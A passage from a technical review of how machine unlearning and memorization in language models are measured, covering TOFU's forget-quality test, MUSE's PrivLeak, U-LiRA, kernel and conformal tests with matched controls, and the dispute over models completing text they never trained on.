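Maini and colleagues chose the truth ratio over plain probability because models retrained with different random seeds can assign different probabilities to the same answer. As a check, they compared Llama 2 7B with the smaller Phi-1.5 on data both had trained on, and got a p-value of 0.90. Comparing a Llama 2 model trained on all the authors with one trained without the forget set gave about $2 \times 10^{-19}$, so the test can detect an obvious failure. None of the four unlearning methods they tried passed on the smallest forget set, even after ten epochs. Some passed on the larger sets, but by then the models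 were unusable.

### Why 0.05 is a moving threshold

The pass mark looks fixed, but the gap that it allows depends on the number of questions. When both models answer the same $n$ questions, the test fails a model at a gap of roughly

$$D \approx 1.36\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

| Questions in the forget set | Gap at which a model fails | p-value of a gap of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
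| 400 | 0.10 | 0.0002 |

So a model whose truth ratios always differ from the retrained model's by the same amount would easily pass the test on two authors but fail it on ten or twenty.

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) tested GUARD-IT, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged and shifts its internal states when a question resembles the forget set. On Llama 3.2 1B, its forget quality was 0.77 for 40 questions and 0.0014 for 200. These are p-values, and they correspond to gaps of 0.15 and 0.19 from the retrained model. The match got slightly worse, but the result went from a comfortable pass to a clear failure, and a gap of 0.19 would have passed with 40 questions.

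Turani and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that forget quality "measures detectability rather than magnitude". They also point out that the p-value has a minimum, which it reaches when the two sets of truth ratios do not overlap at all. The minimum is $1.9 \times 10^{-119}$ with 200 questions and about $1.9 \times 10^{-23}$ with 40, so two models that both fail completely get very different scores if one is tested on 200 questions and the other on 40.

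Small forget sets also make $D$ move in steps of one question, so a single question can decide whether a method passes. *GUARD* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared unlearning methods on the 40-question set, and many of its results are right at the pass mark. A gap of 12/40 gives a p-value of 0.0541, which passes, and a gap of 13/40 gives 0.0286, which fails, with no possible value in between. On Phi-1.5, gradient ascent got the first value and gradient difference, which also trains on the remaining data, got the second. On OPT 2.7B, the results were reversed.

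Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues (2025), in *DP2Unlearning*, are unusual in defending the choice of 0.05. They call it a widely accepted convention and argue that it suits a dataset of 4,000 instances because it "avoids excessive sensitivity to minor distributional shifts". But the test runs only on the forget set, which has 200 questions when the aim is to forget 5% of the 4,000 in TOFU. A larger sample would also make the test more sensitive to small shifts, and with 4,000 questions it would fail a model at a gap of 0.03. The paper also describes the p-value as the probability that the two samples come from the same distribution, which is a common misreading. A high p-value may mean only that there were too few questions to find a difference.

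Passing this test also doesn't show that the model still works. Turani and colleagues used a method called PDU to unlearn data from Llama 3.2 3B and measured a forget quality of 0.58, though the model's answers to the forgotten questions were largely gibberish. TOFU has a separate measure of usefulness for such cases, but the model scored 0.64 on it, close to its 0.67 before unlearning. The problem showed up only with an extra classifier that detects gibberish.

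The test detects when a model merely refuses to answer. When Turani and colleagues instructed the 1B model to decline questions about the forgotten authors, its forget quality on the 40-question set was only 0.003, because the instruction left the probabilities of the true answers largely unchanged.

A simple improvement would be to report $D$ itself and set a limit on it in advance. The limit would then mean the same thing for every forget set, though a small set would still give only a rough estimate of $D$.

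### PrivLeak and errors that cancel out

MUSE, a benchmark that Shi and colleagues built from real news articles and books, relies on a membership-inference attack. Such an attack uses a model's output to guess whether a text was in the training data. The usual summary of its success is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the attack ranks a random text from one group above a random text from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. MUSE runs the attack on the forget set and on held-out text, and compares the results for the unlearned and the retrained model:

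$$\mathrm{PrivLeak} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{unlearned}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{retrained}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{retrained}}} \times 100$$

The retrained model was trained on neither group, so its AUC should be near 0.5. It may differ somewhat from 0.5, for instance because the two groups of articles cover different events, and comparing against the retrained model corrects for this. The target for the comparison is zero. A strongly negative value means the model still retains the forget set, and a strongly positive one means it assigns the texts a lower probability than a retrained model would.

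The gradient-based methods in Turani and colleagues' comparison scored between 62.6 and 109.5 on the news articles, while GUARD-IT scored −1.0. A score of 109.5 means the unlearned model's AUC is more than twice the retrained model's. If the retrained model's AUC is near 0.5, the attack can identify almost every unlearned article by its unusually low probability. This is the Streisand effect described in the previous section, and it is a failure under PrivLeak but would be a success under the unseen-text rule.

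GUARD-IT also overshot when Turani and colleagues ran five such attacks on TOFU. Before unlearning, all five separated the forget set from held-out text almost perfectly. Afterwards, four of them had an AUC of about 0.25, which an attacker who knows about the defence can raise to 0.75 by reversing the guesses. GUARD-IT had nevertheless passed TOFU's own test on the smallest forget set.

PrivLeak can miss leakage because the AUC is an average over pairs of texts. If an unlearned model assigns half the forget set a far higher probability than any held-out text and the other half a far lower one, the attack ranks half the pairs correctly and the AUC is exactly 0.5. PrivLeak would be near zero, although an attacker who looked for extreme values in both directions could identify every sequence. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would detect this pattern. But it compares two collections of truth ratios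 without matching them question by question, so it would miss a model that remembers one author and has over-forgotten another as long as the two overall distributions are similar.

### Testing one sequence with many models

To avoid both problems, the evaluator has to compare different models on the same sequence. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) do this with a test called U-LiRA in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*. The evaluator draws many random training sets that include the example. For each set, the evaluator trains one model on the full set and then unlearns the example, and trains another model on the set without the example. The evaluator then takes the probability $p$ that each model assigns to the correct output for the example and converts it to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Finally, the evaluator fits one normal curve to the values from the unlearned models and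 another to the values from the retrained models.

The model under test then supplies one more value, $o$. The test calculates how well each curve accounts for it, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for the unlearned models and $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are those for the retrained ones:

$$p_{\mathrm{member}} = \frac{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu,\sigma^2)}{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu,\sigma^2) + \mathcal{N}(o;\hat\mu,\hat\sigma^2)}$$

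If the result is above 50%, the model is judged to have once trained on the example. Suppose that the unlearned models average 1 and the retrained ones 0, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. A value of 1.2 then gives a result of 94%. After perfect unlearning, the two distributions are the same and the result is 50% for every example. Unlike TOFU's pass mark, this threshold does not depend on the number of sequences in the forget set.

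For their main experiment, Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images. They ran each unlearning method on 40 forget sets of 200 images per classifier, which produced 10,240 unlearned models. A simpler attack that used one rule for all images was right more than 78% of the time before unlearning. After the two best unlearning methods, its accuracy fell below 55%, which looks almost like success because guessing would be right half the time. U-LiRA nearly always did better than the simpler attack, even though the simpler attack could learn from the model it was attacking. They saw a similar difference between the attacks on PaLM 2, a language model.

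They also found that unlearning protected some images while making others easier to identify. Under two leading methods, more than half of the images not meant to be removed became more exposed. Forget quality and PrivLeak assess only the forget set, so neither would reveal this.

U-LiRA gives the most direct answer to a person who asks about one document, but it requires too much computation for most language models. Maini and colleagues considered a similar evaluation from a 2023 unlearning competition and rejected it as computationally infeasible because it required more than 500 copies of the model. U-LiRA also assumes an attacker who knows the training procedure and can draw on similar data. Hayes and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that weak attacks make an unlearning method look safer than it is.

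### Properly retrained models can fail

One way to check a test of forgetting is to give it a model that cannot remember the data. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026) did this in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* with a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 and a forget set of ten random images. They compared several unlearning methods with retraining, and added two models also trained from scratch without the ten images. One used a different batch size (the number of images processed before each update), and the other trained for half as many steps.

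They used two-sample tests, which compare a sample of outputs from each of two sources to check whether both follow the same distribution. TOFU's test is a simple example. Three of the four tests for an exact match rejected both properly retrained models every time. The outputs did differ, but because batch size and training length affect a model, not because of the ten images.

Tolerating small differences does not fully solve this problem. One of the tests, based on a measure called the hockey-stick divergence, ignores differences up to a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. When Ribero and colleagues repeated it with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it still rejected the model trained for half the steps in every run and the one trained with a different batch size in 40% of runs. It accepted two of the unlearning methods in 90% of runs and a third in all of them. A model that had never seen the images was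 therefore rejected more often than several that had.

The experiment shows that "the retrained model" is not a single fixed standard, since a developer can retrain in many legitimate ways and a sensitive enough test will distinguish the resulting models. It doesn't show how often a retrained language model would fail TOFU, because it involved one small classifier and its tests were more sensitive than a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on 40 questions.

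### Closer to the retrained or the original model

Ribero and colleagues would ideally test whether the unlearned model matches any of the models that someone could get by retraining on the remaining data, whatever the training procedure. They know of no practical way to do this and leave it as an open problem. Instead they propose a three-sample test that brings in the original model, $M$. It asks whether the unlearned model $M_U$ is at least as close to the retrained model $M_R$ as to the original:

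$$H_0:\ \mathrm{MMD}(M_U, M_R) \le \mathrm{MMD}(M_U, M)$$

MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) is a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. The test rejects a model only if there is clear evidence that it is closer to the original. The table shows how often each test rejected each model.

| Model | Two-sample test, exact match (MMD) | Two-sample test, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Three-sample test |
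|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pruning | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Random labels | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Retrained, half the steps | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Retrained, other batch size | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The three-sample test accepts both retrained models and rejects three of the four unlearning methods. Ribero and colleagues used simplified versions of those methods and warn against treating the results as a ranking.

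The new test solves the problem it was designed to solve, but a model can pass without closely matching the retrained model. A model at a distance of 0.49 from the retrained model and 0.51 from the original passes, though it is only slightly closer to the retrained one. A model also passes if unlearning has pushed it well past the retrained model, to a distance of 5 from it and 6 from the original, even though an attacker might easily notice the change. And because the test compares overall distributions, a single sequence that remains perfectly memorized may not affect the result. The test is therefore better suited to checking whether an unlearning method moves models in the right direction than to checking whether a particular person's data is gone.

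Some methods may be unable to meet the full standard. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, call retraining the gold standard, but prove that an unlearning method with access only to the trained model and the forget set cannot always match it. Their simplest example is a program that is given labelled points on a line and stores only the leftmost positive one. Two datasets can share that point but differ in the next positive one. Both produce the same model, so when the shared point must be deleted, the method receives the same input in both cases. Retraining would produce a different model for each dataset, and no single output can match both.

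The proofs cover simple learning programs and require success on every possible dataset, so they do not rule out good results on a typical language model. But Radić and colleagues count gradient ascent on the forget set, which Jang and colleagues use, among the methods that work with this limited information or close to it. When such a method fails to match the retrained model's score, the model may no longer contain the information the method needed. Access to the remaining training data removes this obstacle.

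### The cost of retraining and what evaluators use instead

Hayes and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. Few developers could afford to retrain such a model for each deletion request, so in practice researchers mostly use the rule to judge unlearning methods on small problems, hoping that a method that passes there also works on a large model.

Fine-tuning is the most common substitute. Al Mahmud and colleagues say they could not afford to train a large language model from scratch, so their "retrained" model is an existing one fine-tuned on the TOFU authors to be kept. This gives a clean comparison, because the base model has no information about any of the authors. But the model learns the facts to be forgotten at the end of its training, from several passes over a tiny dataset. An address that appeared once among trillions of tokens early in training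 may be stored differently. Every new base model also needs its own reference model. TOFU had none for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, so Turani and colleagues had to make them.

Developers can also prepare for deletion before they train. SISA splits the data into parts and trains a separate model on each, so deleting a record requires retraining only the model whose part contained it. Al Mahmud and colleagues consider this impractical for language models because it requires extra storage and computation. Their own framework first trains a base model with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit how much any one record can affect the result. For each deletion request, the developer returns to that base model and fine-tunes it on the remaining data. This took half as many passes as retraining (five instead of ten for Phi-1.5). Neither approach helps with a model that has already been trained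 without such preparation.

Baluta and colleagues used one reference model for six forget sets. They trained a translation model with 220 million parameters on a standard dataset plus all six sets, each of 512 examples, and trained the reference on the standard dataset alone. Strictly, each forget set needs its own reference, trained with the other five included, but they judged the difference too small to matter. The reference also helped show when unlearning had gone on too long. After a full pass of gradient ascent on ordinary sentences, the distribution of their probabilities no longer resembled the reference model's at all. Stopping earlier, once the gap between the two models had fallen below a chosen level, gave a closer match.

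They also propose a measure, relative exposure, that needs no retrained model. It starts from a score that compares the sequence's loss under a model $\theta$, written $\ell_x$, with the losses $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$ of $n$ unseen reference texts under the same model:

$$g(x;\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\ell_x}{\ell_x+\ell_j}$$

A sequence with the same loss as the reference texts scores 1/2. If its loss is 20 and theirs is 60, it scores 1/4, which means that the model finds it unusually probable. The evaluator then collects a second group of unseen texts, $R_x$, that resemble $x$, and takes their average score under the original model as an estimate of what $x$ would score under a retrained one:

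$$\mathrm{RelEx}(x) = \log_2\Big(\operatorname*{mean}_{r \in R_x}\, g(r;\theta_S)\Big) - \log_2 g(x;\theta_U)$$

If the similar texts average 1/2 and the unlearned sequence scores 1/4, its relative exposure is 1, whereas the target is zero. Baluta and colleagues report that this measure is as good an indicator of unlearning quality as the version that uses a real reference model. They expect it to be most accurate when the forget set is small.

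Relative exposure avoids retraining, but the evaluator again has to choose comparison texts, and the result is reliable only if they closely resemble $x$. Because the formula averages over those texts, it also doesn't show how much scores normally vary among unseen texts, or how far from the average a score must be to count as evidence of memorization.

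## Setting the threshold by a chosen false-alarm rate

Texts the model never saw vary widely in how predictable they are, so a threshold at their average score flags many of them. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues have the evaluator first choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, such as one in a thousand. The evaluator then scores a large sample of unseen texts as controls and sets the threshold high enough that an unseen text would exceed it no more often than the chosen rate.

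The method is a conformal test, which assesses a new value by its rank among comparable values. It needs only one model, whereas U-LiRA needs many, and it does not assume that the scores follow a distribution of any particular shape.

### From control scores to a threshold

Let $W_1, \dots, W_N$ be the controls and $s$ the tested sequence. The p-value of $s$ is

$$\hat{p}(s) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : \mathrm{score}(W_i) \ge \mathrm{score}(s)\}}{N+1}$$

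The numerator counts the controls that score at least as high as $s$, plus $s$ itself. A p-value of 0.02 therefore puts $s$ in the top 2% of all $N+1$ scores. The evaluator chooses a target false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and computes

$$K = \lfloor \alpha (N+1) \rfloor, \qquad \alpha_N = \frac{K}{N+1}$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The threshold $\tau$ is the $K$-th highest control score, and $s$ counts as retained if it scores strictly above $\tau$. This is equivalent to a p-value of at most $\alpha$, because $s$ beats the $K$-th highest control exactly when no more than $K-1$ controls score as high as it does.

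Suppose that an evaluator has 19 controls with these generation probabilities, in percent:

31, 12, 8, 6.5, 4.1, 3, 2.2, 1.7, 1.1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01, 0

With a target of 10%, $K = \lfloor 0.10 \times 20 \rfloor = 2$, so the threshold is the second-highest score, 12%. With a target of 5%, $K = 1$ and the threshold is 31%.

| Score of the tested sequence | Controls at least as high | p-value | Verdict at 10% | Verdict at 5% |
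|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 0.05 | Retained | Retained |
| 15% | 1 | 0.10 | Retained | No claim |
| 12% | 2 | 0.15 | No claim | No claim |
| 5% | 4 | 0.25 | No claim | No claim |

These 19 scores average 3.8%. Under the unseen-text rule, that average would be the threshold, and five of the 19 controls (26%) would count as retained.

The number of controls limits how strict the test can be. With 19 controls, the lowest usable false-alarm rate is 1/20, or 5%. A target of 4% gives $K = \lfloor 0.8 \rfloor = 0$, so no sequence can count as retained, however high its score.

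Cooper and colleagues used 5,000 controls and a target false-alarm rate of 0.1%. This gives $K = \lfloor 0.001 \times 5001 \rfloor = 5$, so the threshold is the fifth-highest control score and $\alpha_N$ is 5/5001, or 0.09998%. With that many controls, an evaluator could set the rate as low as 1/5001, about 0.02%.

### Why the rate holds

Suppose that the tested sequence is really a non-member, chosen in the same way as the 19 controls. Nothing then sets it apart from them. If someone shuffled the 20 texts, any of them could equally well be the one under test. Statisticians call such scores exchangeable. The tested sequence is equally likely to have any rank from first to 20th, and it counts as retained only if it ranks first or second, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%. For a non-member $S$ and any number of controls,

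$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{score}(S) > \tau\big] \;\le\; \frac{K}{N+1} = \alpha_N \;\le\; \alpha$$

The first relation is an equality when no two scores are the same. The proof breaks ties at random, which keeps every rank equally likely. The actual test instead counts every tie against the tested sequence, so ties can only make false alarms rarer.

The argument works for any memorization score, but the evaluator must fix the target rate and the whole scoring procedure before looking at any scores. An evaluator who tries ten prompts on the tested sequence and keeps the highest score has to do the same for every control. Otherwise the tested sequence gets ten chances to rank highly and each control gets only one.

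### The certified rate and the true rate

Cooper and colleagues call $\alpha_N$ the certified rate. It describes the procedure, averaged over all the control samples an evaluator might have drawn. Each sample gives a threshold with its own true false-alarm rate, which is the share of all comparable non-members that score above it. Finding this rate would require scoring every such text.

The evaluator can still work out how far the true rate is likely to be from the certified one. For each control, consider the share of all non-members that score above it. If the controls are independent random draws, this share is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The threshold is the $K$-th highest control score, so its true false-alarm rate $\alpha^*$ is the $K$-th smallest of $N$ such random values, which has a standard distribution:

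$$\alpha^* \sim \mathrm{Beta}(K,\; N-K+1), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\alpha^*] = \frac{K}{N+1} = \alpha_N$$

With 5,000 controls and $K = 5$, the true false-alarm rate is between 0.032% and 0.205% for 95% of control samples. It exceeds the certified rate of 0.1% in 44% of samples, so an evaluator can't be confident that a particular threshold meets that limit. For 95% confidence, the evaluator has to quote 0.18%.

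The range is much wider with few controls. For the 19 invented scores and $K = 2$, the certified rate is 10%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 1.3% to 26%. A stricter threshold also needs more controls, because using the highest control score as the threshold makes the true rate less certain relative to the certified one. With 5,000 controls, the upper limit on the true rate at 90% confidence is 1.6 times the certified rate for $K = 5$ and 2.3 times for $K = 1$.

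This calculation needs stronger assumptions than the rank argument does. It requires independent draws and scores that don't tie near the threshold, so it doesn't apply to exact greedy match, where every score is 0 or 1.

### What makes a control a match

The rank argument fails if the controls differ from the tested sequence in a way that affects the score. The controls should match the sequence in source, format and length, and the evaluator must score them with the same model, prompts and decoding method. For an email, suitable controls might be emails of similar length and style written after the model's training cutoff.

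Good controls also prevent false alarms from prompts that contain the answer, such as an instruction to repeat a passage. When Cooper and colleagues gave this instruction to a chat version of OLMo 2 32B, it repeated 70.1% of 3,000 training passages exactly and 70.6% of 3,000 later passages. Anything that makes all texts easier to reproduce also raises the threshold, so the test doesn't support a claim of memorization here.

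Poorly chosen controls can cause many false alarms. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) use the same p-value to test whether an image generator reproduces particular training images. When they ranked each image among random images, they wrongly flagged 596 of 2,365 control images, about one in four. The cause, which they call semantic leakage, is that pictures generated from an image's caption tend to look more like that image than like random ones, even if the model hasn't memorized it. They fixed this by using control images that the model had not memorized, each with pictures generated in the same way as for the tested image. With these controls, they identified 36 of 61 images from a memorization benchmark as reproduced, and wrongly flagged held-out controls in only 0.01% of the ways they split the data.

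Language models have a similar problem. If an evaluator tests a software licence against controls taken from novels, the threshold will be too low for licences, and the actual false-alarm rate could be far above the certified one. Controls that turn out to be in the training data have the opposite effect and make false alarms less likely.

Sometimes no closely matched control text exists. Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories are almost certainly in the training data of every large model, and there will be no new ones by him to use as controls. Cooper and colleagues suggest using a broader set of controls, such as other mysteries that the model never trained on, and reporting that choice openly. A verdict of memorization then means that the story is easier to generate than unseen mysteries in general, and part of that difference may come from Doyle's style or from how often people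 quote him.

### Wikipedia passages of 10 and 50 tokens

Wikipedia entries from different years match unusually well because they share a format and a house style. Cooper and colleagues' experiment on OLMo 2 32B took its training passages from entries dated from January 2021 to December 2023 and its controls from entries dated 2024. Some mismatch may remain, since the 2024 entries can mention people and events new to the model. This would make the controls slightly harder to predict and the threshold slightly too low.

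With greedy decoding, the only useful threshold is 0, so any sequence the model reproduces exactly counts as retained. The controls determine the false-alarm rate, and the evaluator can't choose it. With 10-token suffixes, the model reproduced 91 of the 5,000 controls. Adding one to both counts for the tested sequence gives the certified rate of 92/5001, or 1.84%.

That is about 24% of the 7.54% rate for training passages, while for 50-token suffixes the share is about 5%. These shares apply to the reproduced passages as a group and can't be used to identify which ones the model had memorized.

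These results don't show which suffix length reveals more memorization, because the false-alarm rate was about 46 times higher for the short suffixes. To compare the two lengths at the same rate, Cooper and colleagues replaced exact match with the generation probability under top-k sampling ($k = 40$), which lets them move the threshold. They then computed the calibrated memorization rate, which is the share of members above the threshold minus the share of non-members above it:

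$$M(\tau) = \Pr[\mathrm{score} > \tau \mid \text{member}] - \Pr[\mathrm{score} > \tau \mid \text{non-member}]$$

In practice, they subtract the certified rate, because the true rate for non-members is unknown and the certified rate is its average.

| | 10-token suffixes | 50-token suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| Members reproduced, greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| Certified false-alarm rate, greedy decoding | 1.84% | 0.04% |
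| Members above the threshold at a rate of 0.1% | 1.16% | 2.74% |
| Calibrated memorization rate at 0.1% | 1.06% | 2.64% |

At the same false-alarm rate, the 50-token suffixes show about two and a half times as much memorization as the 10-token ones, although the model reproduced only a tenth as many of them with greedy decoding. Many 10-token continuations are nearly certain even in unseen text, so the threshold for counting a short suffix as memorized was 0.95. Unseen 50-token suffixes almost never have a noticeable probability, so a long suffix counts as memorized even if its probability is only 1 in 100,000.

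The calibrated rate is a lower bound on the share of members that the model has memorized. Suppose this share is $m$, all of the memorized members pass, and the rest pass at the same rate $a$ as non-members. The share of members that pass is then $m + (1-m)a$. Subtracting $a$ gives the calibrated rate, $m(1-a)$, which is at most $m$. If some memorized passages score below the threshold, the calibrated rate is even lower.

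The measured memorization rate also depends on the chosen false-alarm rate and is hard to interpret without it. For 50-token suffixes, it rises from 2.64% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to about 9% at 1% and 18% at 10%. A looser threshold detects more memorization in the group but makes individual verdicts less reliable. At a 10% false-alarm rate, about 28% of members pass the threshold, and predictability alone could account for more than a third of those.

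### A ratio that discounts common phrases

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, discount predictability without using unseen text. A model might continue "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because this is a common placeholder name, even if the sentence appears in its training data. Bayes' rule separates two reasons why a suffix $s$ may be probable after a prefix $p$:

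$$P(s \mid p) = P(s) \cdot \frac{P(p \mid s)}{P(p)}$$

The suffix may be common in general, which makes $P(s)$ large, or it may be closely tied to this prefix, which makes the fraction large. The fraction equals $P(s \mid p)/P(s)$, and a sequence counts as memorized only if it passes two thresholds:

$$P(s \mid p) > m \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{P(s \mid p)}{P(s)} > n$$

To estimate $P(s)$, Tiwari and colleagues give the model 5,000 random prefixes from its training data and average the probability of $s$ after each one. Suppose a placeholder name has a probability of 10% after its own prefix and an average of 4% after random ones, a ratio of 2.5. If a rare name also has a probability of 10% after its own prefix but averages 1 in 100,000 after random ones, its ratio is 10,000. In their results, "special prosecutor Leon Jaworski" scores 3.0 and "misguided members of the Autonomie Club" scores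 3,358.

The threshold $m$ reflects how much risk of leakage the evaluator accepts. Tiwari and colleagues set it to 1% for four-token suffixes and 0.01% for 50-token suffixes. They set $n$ to the average ratio for stock phrases that any model can complete, such as "Thank you for your time and consideration", and they split each phrase in the middle. They list seven short phrases and five longer passages, and recompute the average for every model.

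They checked the ratio against retraining. They took 50 prefix-suffix pairs from Wikipedia text, trained a small GPT-2 model on everything, and, for each pair, trained another model without it. The drop in the suffix's probability after removing the pair correlated with the ratio at 0.71. They conclude that the ratio is useful for ranking sequences, but its values can't replace those of the retraining measure.

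They then applied it to LLaMA and OPT models with up to 13 billion parameters. On the largest models, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that passed the first threshold failed the second. The failure rate was highest for four-token names, many of them of countries, politicians and celebrities. About 40% of a sample of 1,000 sequences from the Training Data Extraction Challenge also failed, although each occurs only once in the Pile. Jang and colleagues took their forget sets from the same challenge. If this is right, many of the standard test cases for unlearning consist partly of common text. Tiwari and colleagues expect unlearning to fail largely on such text, because the model can still produce it from the rest of its training data.

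The threshold $n$ is the weak part of the method. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee a fixed false-positive rate. It averages the values for a handful of phrases, so some of those phrases will usually exceed it, though the model can complete all of them easily. The phrases also almost certainly appear many times in the training data, and Cooper and colleagues would not accept them as controls. In practice, the exact value of $n$ made little difference. For four-token suffixes, the number of memorized sequences stayed stable until $n$ fell to less than half its calibrated value, and for 50-token suffixes the count was between 4 and 29 at every setting.

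The ratio can also be high for suffixes that are predictable from their prefix, because it discounts only suffixes that are common after unrelated text. "Wednesday, Thursday, Friday" is rare after a random prefix but almost certain after "Monday, Tuesday", so its ratio is high even if the model hasn't memorized a particular document. Matched controls handle this case better because they would include other predictable lists, which would score just as high. An evaluator could combine the two methods by using the ratio as the score in a conformal test, which would have a certified false-alarm rate.

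### Models that complete text they never trained on

Other researchers doubt that reproducing a text is good evidence of memorization. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained GPT-2-style models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. For each model, they collected every 50-token document opening whose second half the model could reproduce exactly when given the first half. The 1.6-billion-parameter model could do this for 151,598 sequences. They then deleted these sequences wherever they occurred in the training data and trained a new model from scratch on the rest.

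The new model still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stricter filter, which deleted any passage that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences. This removed about 31% of the training data, and a model trained on the rest still completed about 1% of the sequences.

The surviving sequences help explain the result. After the weak filter, they included a genealogy website's question about where the Irish McSweeney family came from, and the same question about the English Ragsdale family. A model that has read this template for hundreds of surnames can fill it in for another. After the strict filter, most of what remained was simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with the weak filter on a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. Many of the sequences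 it had memorized were also software licences and other boilerplate.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, argue more generally that a correct output alone can't separate memory from generalization, because a model can correctly answer a sum it has never seen. They trained many small models on deduplicated 64-token sequences of web text and checked how often the models completed a sequence from its first 32 tokens. With very small training sets, the models completed every training sequence. As the training set grew, the rate fell until it almost equalled the rate on 10,000 test sequences. They conclude that with enough deduplicated data, generalization explains all successful extraction.

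Their own measure counts the bits of information that a model $\hat\theta$ holds about a text beyond what a reference model $\theta$ already provides:

$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \log_2 \max\{p(x \mid \hat\theta),\, p(x \mid \theta)\} - \log_2 p(x \mid \theta)$$

If the reference model gives a text a probability of one in a million and the tested model gives it one in a thousand, the tested model has memorized about 10 bits of it. In the text experiments, the reference model is trained on a much larger dataset that includes the tested model's training set. Unlike a retrained model, the reference model has therefore seen the text too, but as a much smaller part of its training.

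### The reply about near-duplicates

Cooper and colleagues reply that the training data contained close matches to many of these "unseen" texts. They count a sequence as a member if the training data contain anything within a set distance of it, such as a few changed tokens. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Morris and colleagues removed such near-duplicates from the texts they treated as non-members, so some of the completions may be ordinary memorization of a slightly different copy.

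This is a strong reply to the 40% result, and Liu and colleagues supply much of the evidence for it. They searched the training data for text similar to a random sample of the surviving sequences and found near-duplicates of every sequence in the sample. They also report no cases of what they call creative generalization, where a model produces text without reconstructing it from similar passages or continuing a recognizable pattern.

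The reply is less complete for the remaining 1%. Roman numerals are predictable even without a near-duplicate, so these completions are false alarms for anyone who treats a match as proof. Matched controls address this problem. If the controls include other counting sequences, those sequences will score just as high and raise the threshold.

Morris and colleagues compared training text with unseen text, and their result is compatible with a conformal test that finds no difference between the two. That result doesn't carry over to every model. OLMo 2 32B reproduced 37 training passages of 50 tokens and only one control, so a difference between seen and unseen text remained at that length. Real training data also contain many repeated passages, which Morris and colleagues deliberately removed.

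A second experiment by Liu and colleagues raises an objection that is harder to answer. They took texts of about 1,000 characters that were too recent to be in the models' training data, made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each, for example by replacing tokens at random positions, and fine-tuned models on these copies. A model with only half a billion parameters could then reproduce an original text exactly even when about half the tokens in every copy were random. Under a definition based on a small distance, the original would be a non-member because none of the copies is close to it, although the model clearly learned it from them. A developer could use this method to hide training on a protected text. Liu and colleagues did not find the same effect with natural data, so it is mainly a problem when someone has tampered with the training set.

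The dispute matters for deletion. If a company deletes one copy of a licence and retrains its model on data with a hundred near-identical licences, the deleted copy counts as forgotten under the retrained-model rule, but may still count as retained under the conformal test because the remaining licences make it a member. Liu and colleagues warn that unlearning alone may therefore not stop a model from generating a sequence. Removing the text itself requires including its near-duplicates in the forget set.

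### A score below the threshold is not evidence of forgetting

The conformal test limits false alarms but not missed leaks. In the Wikipedia experiment, 137 of the 5,000 members passed the threshold for 50-token suffixes at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The other 4,863 were also in the training data, but the test was inconclusive for them.

If an evaluator treats "no claim" as "forgotten", being stricter about false alarms hurts the person who asked for the deletion, because it makes the test easier for the company to pass. In the example with 19 invented controls, a target of 5% sets the threshold at 31%. If unlearning lowers a passage's generation probability from 60% to 30%, the passage no longer counts as retained, but a user who samples from the right prefix will still get it about once in three attempts.

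The p-value is more informative than the verdict here. With a score of 30%, the passage has a p-value of 0.10, because only one of the 19 controls scores at least as high. If unlearning had lowered the score to 0.8%, the p-value would be 0.55, and the passage would look like ordinary unseen text on this test. The test covers only one prompt and one decoding method.

The test also flags only high scores, so it can't detect a sequence that unlearning has made suspiciously improbable. The evaluator could use the same ranking to set a lower limit, flagging sequences that score below almost all the controls, but this would require a different score. Under top-k sampling, 89.6% of the 50-token controls had a probability of exactly zero, and no sequence can score below that. Sampling from the full vocabulary gives every text a probability above zero, which makes a lower limit possible.

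## Forgotten when it cannot be extracted in practice

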